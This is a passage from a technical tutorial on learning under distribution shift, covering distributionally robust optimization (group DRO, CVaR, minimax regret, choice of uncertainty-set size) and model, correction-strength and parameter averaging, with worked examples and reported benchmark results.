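| Divergence ball | Choose any weights with $\mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}[f(w)] \le \delta$ | $\delta = 11.9$ for $f(w) = (w-1)^2$, or 1.38 for $f(w) = w\ln w$ |
| Large subpopulations | Pick any subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha_0$ of the source | $\alpha_0 = 4\%$ |
| Named groups | Mix the groups in any proportions | No size to set |
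| Wasserstein ball | Move examples to new inputs, by an average distance of at most $r$ | $r = 0.98$ bands |

Bounded reweightings and large subpopulations are the same set of distributions when $B = 1/\alpha_0$. For example, a subpopulation that makes up 4% of the source can have at most 25 times the source's density at any input.

In the first four sets, every possible target has the form $w \times p_{\text{src}}$ for some weights $w$, so its probability is zero wherever the source's is. If nobody in the oldest band had signed up, the opponent couldn't add patients from that band under any choice of $B$, $\delta$ or $\alpha_0$. However, for some divergences, *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023) uses a wider definition of the ball, which lets the opponent also put probability on the highest-loss points outside the sample.

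The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Deleting the oldest band from the source raises its distance to the target only from 0.98 to 1.01 bands. But the developer still doesn't know the labels in the missing band. When the opponent moves a 50-year-old volunteer to age 85, the volunteer keeps the same label, unless the distance also allows labels to change with some penalty. So a Wasserstein ball protects against a missing region only if the labels there resemble those nearby.

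### When robustness changes the model

A model that is at least as good as its rivals in every band needs no opponent to find it. Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, turned this observation into a test of whether covariate shift matters for a given class of models. Their opponent chooses weights that depend only on the input:

$$\min_{h}\max_{\alpha}\;\frac1n\sum_i w_\alpha(x_i)\,\ell(h(x_i),y_i), \qquad w_\alpha(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j k_j(x), \qquad \frac1n\sum_i w_\alpha(x_i) = 1, \quad 0 \le \alpha_j \le B.$$

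The $k_j$ are fixed non-negative functions, such as Gaussian bumps or one indicator per age band. For a fixed model, solving a linear programme gives the best $\alpha$. The learner then takes a gradient step on the reweighted loss, and the two steps repeat. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, this finds the minimax model. The full method also penalises model complexity.

A model is a dominant strategy if it has the lowest loss in its class under every weighting the opponent can choose. A correctly specified model trained on unlimited data with log loss is always dominant. Wen and colleagues prove that if a dominant strategy exists, plain ERM finds one, as long as equal weights lie in the interior of the opponent's set. They subtract the dominant model's loss from the ERM model's loss under each weighting $\alpha$. The difference is never negative, and it is zero at equal weights,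 where ERM is optimal. It is also linear in $\alpha$, and a linear function that reaches its minimum in the interior of a set is constant on that set. The two models therefore have the same loss under every weighting.

So robustness to covariate shift matters only if the model is misspecified, at least with unlimited data. Even then it may not matter, because a misspecified class can still contain a dominant strategy. Model C from the section on deciding whether to correct is such a strategy, so minimax training would choose it, as ERM did.

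The test compares the worst-case losses of the ERM and minimax models. With only A and B available, those losses are 40% and 20%, so no dominant strategy exists and a correction could help. Equal losses don't quite prove that a dominant strategy exists, but Wen and colleagues consider the exceptions contrived.

In their 2014 experiments, they fitted straight lines to 500 points. The two worst-case losses were nearly identical when the true relation was a line, but clearly different when it was a cubic. On ten real datasets, linear models showed a significant gap between the losses only for liver disorders and for the fuel economy of cars from different cities. Switching to a flexible Gaussian kernel made both gaps insignificant. Reweighting reduced the test loss on those two datasets. Where the linear model had shown no significant gap, reweighting did not significantly reduce the test loss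 and sometimes increased it.

The test is useful because it needs no target data, but its result depends on how much freedom the opponent has. Wen and colleagues chose a moderate amount, because the test detects a problem in no dataset when the opponent has too little freedom and in every dataset when it has too much. For most datasets, they also used the opponent's weights to create the shifted test data, which favours the method.

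Du and Wu (2021), in *Fair and Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, tested the method independently. They selected training data by education in Adult and by marital status in a Dutch census dataset. Accuracy on Adult was 78.8% for plain logistic regression, 80.5% for the robust version and 81.3% for logistic regression trained on unbiased data. On the Dutch data the figures were 68.2%, 70.4% and 76.7%. Robust training recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to selection bias on Adult and a quarter on the Dutch data.

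### The group DRO update

If the developer can name the groups that might become more common, the game is simpler. The opponent chooses a share $q_g$ for each group $g$, and the loss is linear in those shares, so the worst mix is always a single group:

$$\max_{q}\,\sum_g q_g\,\mathbb{E}_g[\ell(h(x),y)] \;=\; \max_g\,\mathbb{E}_g[\ell(h(x),y)].$$

Training on whichever group is currently worst makes the model jump between groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead change the shares gradually:

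1. Start with equal shares for all groups.
2. Pick a group $g$ at random and draw a training example from it.
3. Compute the current model's loss on that example and multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q \times \text{loss})$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
4. Divide all the shares by their total so that they sum to 1 again.
5. Update the model's parameters with an ordinary gradient step, scaled by $q_g$, and return to step 2.

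The shares start at 33% each. If we hold model A fixed and update all three bands at once, using their error rates as the losses and a step size of 1, the shares are 29%, 30% and 41% after one update and 3%, 5% and 93% after ten. In real training the model changes too, so the oldest band's loss falls as its share grows, until another band has the highest loss or no further improvement is possible.

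When the losses are convex, the average of the models over $T$ steps approaches the minimax solution at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. Sagawa and colleagues also show that, in this case, ordinary weighted training would produce the same model under some fixed set of group weights, but finding those weights requires solving the minimax problem first. When the losses are not convex, such weights may not exist. In their counterexample with two data points, the minimax model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while minimizing any weighted average of the two losses gives a model with a worst-case loss of 1.

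Small groups are a problem for minimax training too. With 1,000 volunteers, it picks B about 89% of the time, compared with 82% for full importance weighting, because A's advantage among younger people no longer counts. A group with only three members could determine the result. Sagawa and colleagues suggest adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. This puts more emphasis on small groups, whose training loss tends to understate their true loss.

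### Every subpopulation above a minimum size

Developers don't always know which groups matter, or have data on who belongs to them. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, protect every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha_0$ of the source, without naming any. The subpopulation may depend on the inputs but not on the labels. The worst-case loss then equals

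$$\min_{\eta}\;\left\{\frac{1}{\alpha_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}\Big[\max\big(L(x) - \eta,\,0\big)\Big] + \eta\right\},$$

where $L(x)$ is the model's average loss on people with input $x$. This is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance for the average loss in the worst cases. For model A and $\alpha_0 = 4\%$, the worst subpopulation consists of the whole oldest band and an equal number from the middle one. Its error is 25%, and the formula gives the same answer at $\eta = 10\%$.

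$L(x)$ is hard to estimate when each input occurs only once. Replacing it with the loss on each individual example avoids this problem, but lets the opponent pick out the people the model happened to get wrong.

| Smallest subpopulation | A, chosen by age | B, chosen by age | A, chosen individually | B, chosen individually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 15.5% | 35.5% | 75.5% |
| 10% | 16% | 16% | 71% | 100% |
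| 4% | 25% | 17.5% | 100% | 100% |

If the opponent chooses by age, B becomes the better model once $\alpha_0$ drops below 10%. If the opponent chooses individuals, B never wins.

Duchi and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a regression through the origin. In their example, 85% of the points lie on the right and have noisy labels, and the other 15% lie on the left and have no noise. The best line for the right-hand group is badly wrong on the left. An opponent who chooses individual points picks mostly noisy ones on the right, so the fitted line still fits the left poorly. If the opponent has to choose points by their inputs alone, the line fits both groups.

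To estimate $L(x)$, Duchi and colleagues suggest collecting several labels for each input where possible, for example by asking several people to label the same text. Otherwise, they restrict the opponent to smooth functions of the input. The guaranteed rate of convergence then gets much worse as the number of input variables grows, although the method did better than the guarantee in their experiments.

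### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

The columns for individually chosen people illustrate a theorem from Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* They consider divergence balls in which the opponent can weight each example separately, and a loss that is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Because all mistakes have the same loss, the opponent does best by giving one large weight to every mistake and one small weight to every correct prediction. The worst-case error therefore depends only on the number of mistakes, and it rises with that number until it reaches 100%. Below that point, the model with the lowest worst-case error is the one with the lowest ordinary error.

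Developers usually train with a smooth loss instead of counting mistakes, but the problem remains. Hu and colleagues prove that, for logistic loss and many others, some robust solution makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier when data is unlimited and the model is unrestricted. With finite data, robust training amounts to ERM with a steeper loss, which makes the model more sensitive to outliers. The objection is weaker for regression, where the developer trains and tests with the same loss, so the steeper loss can provide real protection.

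Hu and colleagues address this by making the opponent give every example in a group the same weight. They tested the method with linear models on eight datasets, grouping examples by label. The table shows error rates on five of the datasets. "Worst-case" means the highest error over all changes in label proportions within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.5.

| Dataset | Ordinary error, ERM | Ordinary error, groups | Worst-case error, ERM | Worst-case error, individual weights | Worst-case error, groups |
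|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Blood | 22.4% | 33.4% | 62.3% | 53.5% | 36.7% |
| Letter | 14.3% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| Phishing | 6.1% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Satimage | 25.2% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |

Individual weights bring little or no benefit on most datasets, as the theory predicts. Grouping lowers the worst-case error a lot on Adult, Blood and Letter, but this is expected because the measure matches its training objective. Grouping also usually raises the ordinary error, and on Satimage it does so by seven points without lowering the worst-case error. The objection therefore rules out only uncertainty sets based on individual weights, and a developer who uses groups still has to choose sensible ones.

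### Noisy groups and minimax regret

Even with sensible groups, the worst group's error may be high because its labels are unpredictable. Suppose no model can get the error in the oldest band below 38%. Model A still errs on 5%, 10% and 40% of people in the youngest, middle and oldest bands, and model B now errs on 15%, 15% and 38%. Minimax training selects B because its error in the oldest band is two points lower, even though its error is ten points higher in the youngest band and five points higher in the middle one.

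Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose minimising the worst regret instead. A model's regret on a target is its loss minus the lowest loss that any model in the class achieves on that target:

$$\min_h \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(h)] - \min_{h'}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(h')]\Big\}.$$

Model A's regret in the three bands is 0, 0 and 2 points, and model B's is 10, 5 and 0, so A is the minimax-regret choice. With the original error rates, A's largest regret is 20 points and B's is 10, so B is still the choice.

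Their own example is a coin whose chance of heads, $\mu$, lies between 0.5 and 1. The learner picks a number $f$ to predict each toss, scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The expected squared error splits into a part the learner controls and a part nobody does:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - z)^2\big] = (f-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu).$$

The noise term is largest at $\mu = 0.5$, so ordinary minimax training gives $f = 0.5$, and its regret reaches 1/4 if the coin always lands heads. Minimising the worst regret gives $f = 0.75$, whose regret never exceeds 1/16.

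Minimax regret can also pick the worse model. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three models and two targets. The first model has losses of 0.50 and 0.9 on the two targets, the second has losses of slightly more than 0.50 and 0.4, and the third has losses of 0 and 1. Because the third model has zero loss on the first target, the other two each have a regret of about 0.5 there. Minimax regret picks the first model because it is very slightly better than the second on the first target, even though its loss on the second target is more than twice as high. Ordinary minimax training picks the second model, which is the more sensible choice.

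Computing the minimax regret model for a finite set of targets takes one extra step, which is to train the best weighted model for each target. The developer then plays a game much like group DRO, using each target's excess loss in the update instead of its loss. The worst regret of the trained model exceeds the best achievable by a term that scales as $\sqrt{M_2/n}$ for large samples, where $M_2$ is the largest second moment of the weights across targets in the set. Training therefore still requires a lot of data when the set includes targets far from the source.

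Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, found another drawback of minimising the worst regret. In their setting, with several sources and squared error, the problem becomes NP-hard when the developer adds general prior knowledge about the target. They instead subtract the loss of always predicting zero, which also removes the noise. The minimax model is then a weighted average of the source models, and an easily solved quadratic programme gives the weights.

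### Choosing the size of the set

A small set may leave out the real target, and a large one can make the model needlessly cautious. For divergence balls over named groups with $f(w) = (w-1)^2$, Hu and colleagues give a formula that shows the trade-off. If $\delta$ is not too large,

$$\text{worst-case error} = \text{ordinary error} + \sqrt{\delta} \times \text{standard deviation of the error across groups}.$$

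On the volunteers, the standard deviation is 5.2 points for model A and 0.7 for model B. Minimax training therefore switches from A to B when $\delta$ passes about 3.2, well before the ball is large enough to contain the real target, at $\delta = 11.9$. The developer can estimate both terms from source data, but can't use that data to determine how large a shift to expect.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the extra target loss for a Wasserstein ball of radius $r$. Let $d$ be the distance from source to target and $K$ the most the loss can change per unit of distance. Leaving out terms that don't depend on $r$, the bound is

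$$K\max(d - r,\,0) \;+\; \Lambda_r,$$

where $\Lambda_r$ is how much the opponent can raise the loss of the source's best model within the ball. A larger radius shrinks the first term and increases the second. If the developer knows $d$ but not the direction of the shift, they recommend $r = d$, which removes the first term. The second is then at most $Kd$, so the bound is no worse than the one for ERM. It isn't always better, though. In their worked example, robust training with a radius below 1 gives exactly the same model as ERM.

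Li and colleagues find that robust satisficing can do better when the developer knows the direction of the shift but may underestimate its size. The developer sets an acceptable loss instead of a radius, and training minimises how fast the loss can rise above that level as the target moves away from the source.

Other recent work chooses the set from data or expert estimates:

- *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) picks the radius by checking how often the robust guarantee holds on held-out batches, instead of picking the one with the lowest validation loss.
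- *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a model to predict a high quantile of the forecast error and uses it as the radius, with a penalty that stops the radius from growing too large.
- *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) replaces the single radius with several local ones, scaled to the smallest set that covers a sample of plausible distributions.
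- *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) sets the radius and the cost of moving each input from estimates of how likely that input is to shift.

All of these still require information about the shift. Held-out volunteers have the same mix of ages as the training volunteers, so a radius that works for them could be far too small for a region where half the patients are old. Past shifts would be a better guide, for example if the health service had already moved earlier models between regions and recorded how the patients differed.

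The price of pessimism is the average accuracy a developer gives up for better results in the worst case. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) measured it on five tabular datasets, for methods that do not use the true group labels:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, neural network | 72.1% | 44.7% |
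| ERM, boosted trees (XGBoost) | 72.9% | 46.0% |
| DRO, large subpopulations (CVaR) | 69.1% | 45.6% |
| DRO, chi-squared ball | 70.0% | 47.8% |
| DRO, Kullback–Leibler ball | 69.0% | 43.2% |

Compared with the ERM network, minimax training over the chi-squared ball raised worst-group accuracy by three points and lowered average accuracy by two. The other two robust methods did worse than ordinary boosted trees on both measures. Results varied widely between datasets. Training over the Kullback–Leibler ball raised worst-group accuracy by almost ten points on one dataset and lowered it by nine on another.

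Robust training doesn't always reduce accuracy when the distribution stays the same. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025), it had about 10% less squared error than ERM on perturbed test inputs, and the advantage was just as large when the probability of a shift was zero. Most of that gain probably comes from regularisation, which a developer could get more simply with an ordinary penalty.

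## Averaging models: predictions, correction strengths and parameters

Importance weighting and minimax training each produce one model, while averaging combines several. Prediction averaging runs every model on each new input and averages the outputs. Averaging over correction strengths fits the same model several times, varying the weighting from none to full importance weighting, and combines the results. Parameter averaging averages the parameters of several networks to make one new network. All three methods reduce errors that differ from model to model, but they can't remove an error that every model makes.

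### Averaging predictions

Davidson and Fan (2006), in *When Efficient Model Averaging Out-Performs Boosting and Bagging*, argue that selection bias makes the single model that looks best unreliable. They start from Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model's prediction by the probability that the model is the right one given the training data. This helps when the data leave doubt about which model is best. With plenty of data, one model takes nearly all the probability and averaging changes little. Under selection bias, that model can still be a poor choice because it is the most probable only for the source distribution.

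The argument also counts against exact Bayesian averaging. Suppose models A and B from the three-band example both give a 90% probability to the label they predict. On 1,000 volunteers, A makes about 71 mistakes and B about 151, so the likelihood of the data is $9^{80}$, or about $10^{76}$, times higher under A. The Bayesian average is therefore effectively model A, which is worse on the target. Averaging can help here only if models that fit the source less well keep a substantial weight. Davidson and Fan present their two methods as approximations to Bayesian averaging, but both give every tree equal weight.

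One of the methods uses random decision trees:

1. At each branching point, pick an input at random, with a random threshold if the input is numeric.
2. Stop when no training examples are left at that point, or when the path is as long as the number of inputs.
3. At the end of each path, record the share of training examples with each label.
4. Build about 30 such trees, average their shares for a new input, and predict the label with the highest average.

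The shape of these trees doesn't depend on the labels. An ordinary tree uses the splits that best separate the labels in the source, so it may never isolate a group that is rare there. Suppose 5% of younger volunteers and 40% of the oldest need hospital care. A tree that never separates the oldest volunteers from the rest predicts about 5.7% for them. If half of the random trees separate them, the average prediction across all the random trees is about 23%, which is closer to 40% but still much too low.

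The other method is the parametric bootstrap. The developer fits a simple model of how the data arise (Davidson and Fan use naive Bayes), draws artificial training sets from it, trains an ordinary decision tree on each, and averages the trees' predicted probabilities. Because the developer fits the simple model to the source, the artificial training sets inherit the selection bias.

Davidson and Fan compared these methods with bagging, which trains trees on random resamples of the real data, and boosting, which trains trees one after another, each focused on the mistakes of earlier trees. They put a random 80% of each dataset in the training set, sorted the training set by its attributes, and deleted the first tenth. The averages used 30 trees, while bagging and boosting used 100. The table shows test error.

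| Dataset | One unpruned tree | Random trees | Parametric bootstrap | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Vote | 3.7% | 2.7% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| Pima | 26.5% | 26.1% | 25.7% | 28.0% | 28.4% |
| Credit | 3.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Wine | 35.3% | 27.8% | 28.0% | 38.2% | 38.1% |

Both averaging methods won on every dataset, but this is weak evidence that they correct selection bias. The published table reports a hundred repetitions, while the same table in Davidson and Fan's preprint reports ten. Even a hundred repetitions reuse the same small datasets. The Wine dataset has only 178 examples, so the random trees' lead over a single tree is about three wines per test set, and bagging's deficit is about one wine.

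The bias was also mild, because deleting a tenth of the training data removes support for roughly a tenth of the target and leaves the rest in the right proportions.

The biggest problem is that Davidson and Fan do not report the same comparison without the bias. When they flipped 20% of the training labels instead of biasing the selection, the random trees beat a single tree on Wine by 11 points, more than under selection bias. Averaging may simply suit small, noisy datasets. The comparison with bagging is also a little unfair, because they changed the software so that bagged trees voted instead of averaging their probabilities.

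Their newsgroup test is more convincing, since the shift came from the passage of time. On the earlier task of separating Middle East posts from gun posts, a single decision tree had an error of 20.3%, compared with 10.5% for the random trees, 9.8% for the parametric bootstrap and 10.7% for boosting. The random trees and the parametric bootstrap had lower errors than all the alternatives on all six pairs of newsgroups. Bagging had the same error as the unpruned tree on five of the six pairs, which suggests that its trees were nearly identical. Resampling may have changed the trees little because the inputs were only ten words.

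Fan and Davidson (2007), in *On Sample Selection Bias and Its Efficient Correction via Model Averaging*, added unlabelled examples to the approach. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2008), in *Knowledge Transfer via Multiple Model Local Structure Mapping*, let each model's weight in the average vary from one input to another. Model B could in principle get most of the weight for old patients, and model A most of the weight for young ones. A developer who wants a single model can choose it by reverse testing, which a later section covers.

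### Averaging over correction strengths

The best exponent for flattening the importance weights varies from sample to sample. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a way to avoid choosing one. They fit a linear model at each exponent on a grid, such as 0, 0.1, and so on up to 1, and mix the fits. If $\hat f_t$ is the fit with exponent $t$, the final model is

$$\hat f_a(x) = \sum_t a_t\,\hat f_t(x), \qquad a_t \ge 0, \qquad \sum_t a_t = 1.$$

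For linear models, averaging the predictions and averaging the coefficients give the same result.

The shares $a_t$ should bring $\hat f_a$ close to $f^*$, the best linear model for the target. Nobody knows $f^*$, but the fully weighted fit $\hat f_1$ estimates it with little bias. The obvious idea is to make $\hat f_a$ close to $\hat f_1$, but that would always select full weighting, noise included. If $\hat f_1$ is unbiased, then at any input

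$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f_a - \hat f_1)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f_a - f^*)^2\big] - 2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat f_a, \hat f_1) + \operatorname{Var}(\hat f_1).$$

The last term does not depend on the shares. The covariance does, and it arises because both fits use the same noisy labels. A mixture that copies the noise in $\hat f_1$ looks better than it is, so the criterion adds the covariance back:

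$$C(a) = \frac{1}{n_{\text{tgt}}}\sum_j \big(\hat f_a(x_j^{\text{tgt}}) - \hat f_1(x_j^{\text{tgt}})\big)^2 \;+\; \phi\,\hat\sigma^2\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\hat\Sigma_{\text{tgt}}\,L_a L_1^\top\big).$$

Here $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated noise variance, $\hat\Sigma_{\text{tgt}}$ is the average of $\psi(x)\psi(x)^\top$ over the unlabelled target inputs, and $L_t$ is the matrix that turns the training labels into the coefficients of $\hat f_t$. $L_a$ is the same mixture of these matrices. Setting $\phi = 2$ matches the identity above. Zhang and colleagues also use $\phi = \ln n$, which penalises noise more heavily. The best shares solve a quadratic programme and can be computed without target labels.

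For a model that predicts one number for everyone, and with only the exponents 0 and 1 on the grid, the solution has a simple form. Let $D$ be the difference between the two fits and $V$ the variance that label noise alone would give this difference. For the three age bands, $V = 11.9\,\hat\sigma^2/n$. The share of the unweighted fit is then

$$a_0 = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\phi}{2}\cdot\frac{V}{D^2}\right).$$

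The mixture relies on the weighted fit when the difference between the fits is large compared with the noise, and on the unweighted fit otherwise. In the earlier example of days in hospital, the unweighted fit is about 1.4 days and the weighted fit about 4.8. With 1,000 volunteers and a noise variance of 10, the unweighted fit gets a share of about 1% with $\phi = 2$ and 4% with $\phi = \ln n$.

Now suppose all three bands have the same average, so the model is correct and $D$ is pure noise. With $\phi = 2$, the mixture uses only the unweighted fit in about 68% of samples, and this percentage does not rise with more data. With $\phi = \ln n$, the percentage is about 94% for 1,000 volunteers and approaches 100% as the sample grows.

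Zhang and colleagues prove in general that the shares concentrate on exponents near zero when the linear model is correct and $\phi$ grows at a suitable rate.

They prove that when the models are misspecified, the chosen mixture is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the ratio of its squared error on the target to that of the best possible mixture approaches 1. The theorem requires bounded importance weights and sufficiently accurate estimates of them. Under these conditions, ordinary full weighting is also asymptotically optimal, because its error and the best mixture's both approach the error that no linear model can avoid. The case for averaging therefore depends on how well it performs on small samples.

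In the simulations, the true relation had six inputs and included small cubic and interaction terms that the linear model left out. The second moment of the importance weights was about 7 for the milder shift and 11 for the stronger one. A sample of 50 was therefore equivalent to about seven equally weighted examples under the milder shift and five under the stronger one, and the model had seven coefficients to estimate. Unweighted fitting did well with few examples and noisy labels, and stronger weighting did better as the noise fell. The mixture with $\phi = \ln n$ stayed competitive throughout. In a separate simulation where the linear model was correct, the unweighted fit's average share of the mixture rose towards 1 as the sample grew from 25 to 1,600, more slowly under stronger shifts.

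The real-data test used US birth records from 2016 to predict birth weights in 2024. The table shows how much each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method in each draw, averaged over 1,000 draws, in thousandths of a square kilogram.

| Source examples | Mixture, $\phi=\ln n$ | Mixture, $\phi=2$ | One exponent, by weighted cross-validation | No weights | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
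| 50 | 10.3 | 10.7 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 14.2 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 150 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The mixture with $\phi = \ln n$ needs only a few extra linear fits and was best at every sample size, but by very little. Birth weights have a standard deviation of about half a kilogram, or a variance of 250 on the table's scale. Even if the model explained half of that variance, the mixture's advantage over no weighting would be less than 1% of the remaining error.

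Survey statisticians had a similar idea earlier. *Model Averaging Methods for Weight Trimming in Generalized Linear Regression Models* uses Bayesian averaging to produce estimates close to the fully weighted ones when bias matters most and close to the unweighted ones when noise matters most.

### Averaging parameters

Running 20 neural networks on every input takes 20 times as much computation as running one. Averaging their parameters leaves only one network to run, but there is no obvious reason why it should work. For example, the network $f(x) = u_1\max(v_1x, 0) + u_2\max(v_2x, 0)$ has two hidden units, and it computes $f(x) = x$ when $u_1 = v_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = v_2 = -1$. Swapping the two units gives a network that computes the same function. But averaging the parameters of these two networks makes every parameter zero, so the resulting network always outputs 0.

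The method works when the networks are close together. Let $\bar\theta$ be the average of the parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$ and $\Delta$ the largest distance of any network from it. Then

$$f(x,\theta_m) = f(x,\bar\theta) + \nabla_\theta f(x,\bar\theta)\cdot(\theta_m - \bar\theta) + O(\Delta^2).$$

Averaging over the networks cancels the middle term, because the differences $\theta_m - \bar\theta$ sum to zero. The averaged network's output therefore equals the average of the individual networks' outputs, up to an error of order $\Delta^2$. Networks usually stay close enough if they start from the same pretrained network and their training settings do not differ too much.

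SWAD, a 2021 method by Junbum Cha and others, averages parameters saved at different points of a single training run. Model soups, which Mitchell Wortsman and others introduced in 2022, average networks from separate runs with different settings, which a developer would otherwise train only to keep the best. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proposed a similar method, DiWA, with a theory of when it helps under distribution shift. (The "weights" in these names are network parameters.)

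For squared error and labels without noise, they split the expected target error of an average of $M$ networks into four terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{tgt}}\Big[\underbrace{\text{bias}^2}_{\text{unchanged by averaging}} + \underbrace{\tfrac1M\,\text{var}}_{\text{shrinks}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}}_{\text{depends on diversity}}\Big] + \underbrace{O(\bar\Delta^2)}_{\text{locality}}.$$

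The bias is the gap between the true label and the average prediction over all possible training runs. The variance measures how much a single run's prediction scatters around that average, and the covariance measures how far the predictions of two runs scatter in the same direction. The locality term accounts for the error from averaging parameters instead of predictions, and $\bar\Delta^2$ is the expected value of $\Delta^2$.

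If the variance is 1 and the correlation between separate runs is 0.3, averaging 20 networks leaves a variance of $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.3 \approx 0.34$. With a correlation of 0.8, as there might be between networks saved during a single run, the variance is 0.81. DiWA therefore uses separate runs with different learning rates, data orders and other settings. But very different settings make the locality term large, and the average can then be worse than its members.

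The type of shift determines which term matters. Let $f_{\text{src}}$ and $f_{\text{tgt}}$ be the true labels in source and target, and $\bar f$ the average prediction over training runs. If $\bar f$ is accurate on the source, the squared bias on the target is approximately

$$\int_{\text{shared support}} (f_{\text{tgt}} - f_{\text{src}})^2\,p_{\text{tgt}}\,dx \;+\; \int_{\text{missing support}} (f_{\text{tgt}} - \bar f)^2\,p_{\text{tgt}}\,dx.$$

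Covariate shift makes the first integral zero, and full support makes the second one zero. But the variance grows as the target inputs move away from the source inputs. Ramé and colleagues prove this for very wide networks whose training examples are not too similar to one another. They measure the distance between the two sets of inputs with the same type of distance that kernel mean matching minimises. Where training examples are scarce, they constrain the networks less, so different runs disagree more and averaging can remove more variance.

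This applies only to the randomness of training. If every run uses the same 1,000 volunteers, every network learns about the oldest band from the same 20 people. If those 20 happen to be unrepresentative, the resulting error affects every network, and averaging doesn't remove it.

### When every model makes the same mistake

Suppose nobody in the oldest band signed up. We train twenty models on data in which patients average 1 day in hospital in the youngest band and 2 in the middle one. The models' predictions for the oldest band are uncorrelated with each other and have a mean of 3 days and a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the expected squared error in that band.

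| True average in the oldest band | One model | Average of 20 models | Average of infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $0 + 1 = 1$ | 0.05 | 0 |
| 8 days | $5^2 + 1 = 26$ | 25.05 | 25 |

Averaging 20 models removes 95% of the error if they extrapolate correctly on average, but less than 4% if the truth is 8 days. The developer sees the same 20 predictions in both cases, and their scatter suggests an error of about one day even when the real error is five. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that they are right about a region with no source data.

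A reversed correlation causes the same failure on inputs that the source data does cover. ColoredMNIST is a set of handwritten digits whose colour usually matches the label in the training images but doesn't match it in 90% of the test images. A network that used only colour would be right 10% of the time. In Ramé and colleagues' tests, all the networks had learned to rely on colour, so a single network scored 10.3%, prediction averaging over 20 networks scored 9.9%, and DiWA scored 10.6%.

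Averaging can lose the benefit of a rare good model. A single network selected using target labels reached 21.5%, while the average of all 20 reached 10.6%.

### Tests of parameter averaging

DomainBed is a benchmark of five image datasets, each covering several domains, such as photos, clip art and paintings. Researchers train on all but one domain and test on the one left out. The shifts are mainly in the inputs, the kind of shift for which the theory predicts that averaging will help. In 2022, Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows average accuracy over the five datasets for two ways of initialising the final layer.

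| Method | Random final layer | Final layer trained first |
|---|---|---|
| One network (ERM) | 64.6% | 65.6% |
| Parameters averaged along one run | 66.6% | 67.1% |
| Predictions averaged, 20 runs | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| DiWA, 20 runs | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| DiWA, 60 runs | 67.1% | 68.0% |

Averaging adds about two points of accuracy, and parameter averaging does roughly as well as prediction averaging with a fraction of the compute at inference. It is less clear that averaging separate runs is better than averaging checkpoints from one run. Ramé and colleagues report that DiWA, which uses separate runs, beats SWAD, which uses one, by 68.0% to 66.9%, but SWAD started from a random final layer. When DiWA starts that way too, its lead is only 0.2 points, even with 60 runs.

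A few bad runs can also spoil the average. On TerraIncognita, one of the five datasets, averaging all 20 networks from a random final layer gave 48.9%, barely above the single network's 48.3%. A selective version, which ranks the networks by validation accuracy and adds each one only if the average does not get worse, raised this to 50.5%. The validation images come from the source, so this check can remove networks that trained badly but can't detect a mistake they all share.

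Averaged networks are also a better starting point than a single network when the developer has some target labels. On one dataset, Ramé and colleagues retrained only the final layer on 20% of the images from the left-out domain. Accuracy was 70.4% with DiWA's features and 68.0% with a single network's features. Without target labels, accuracy was 67.3% and 62.9%, respectively.

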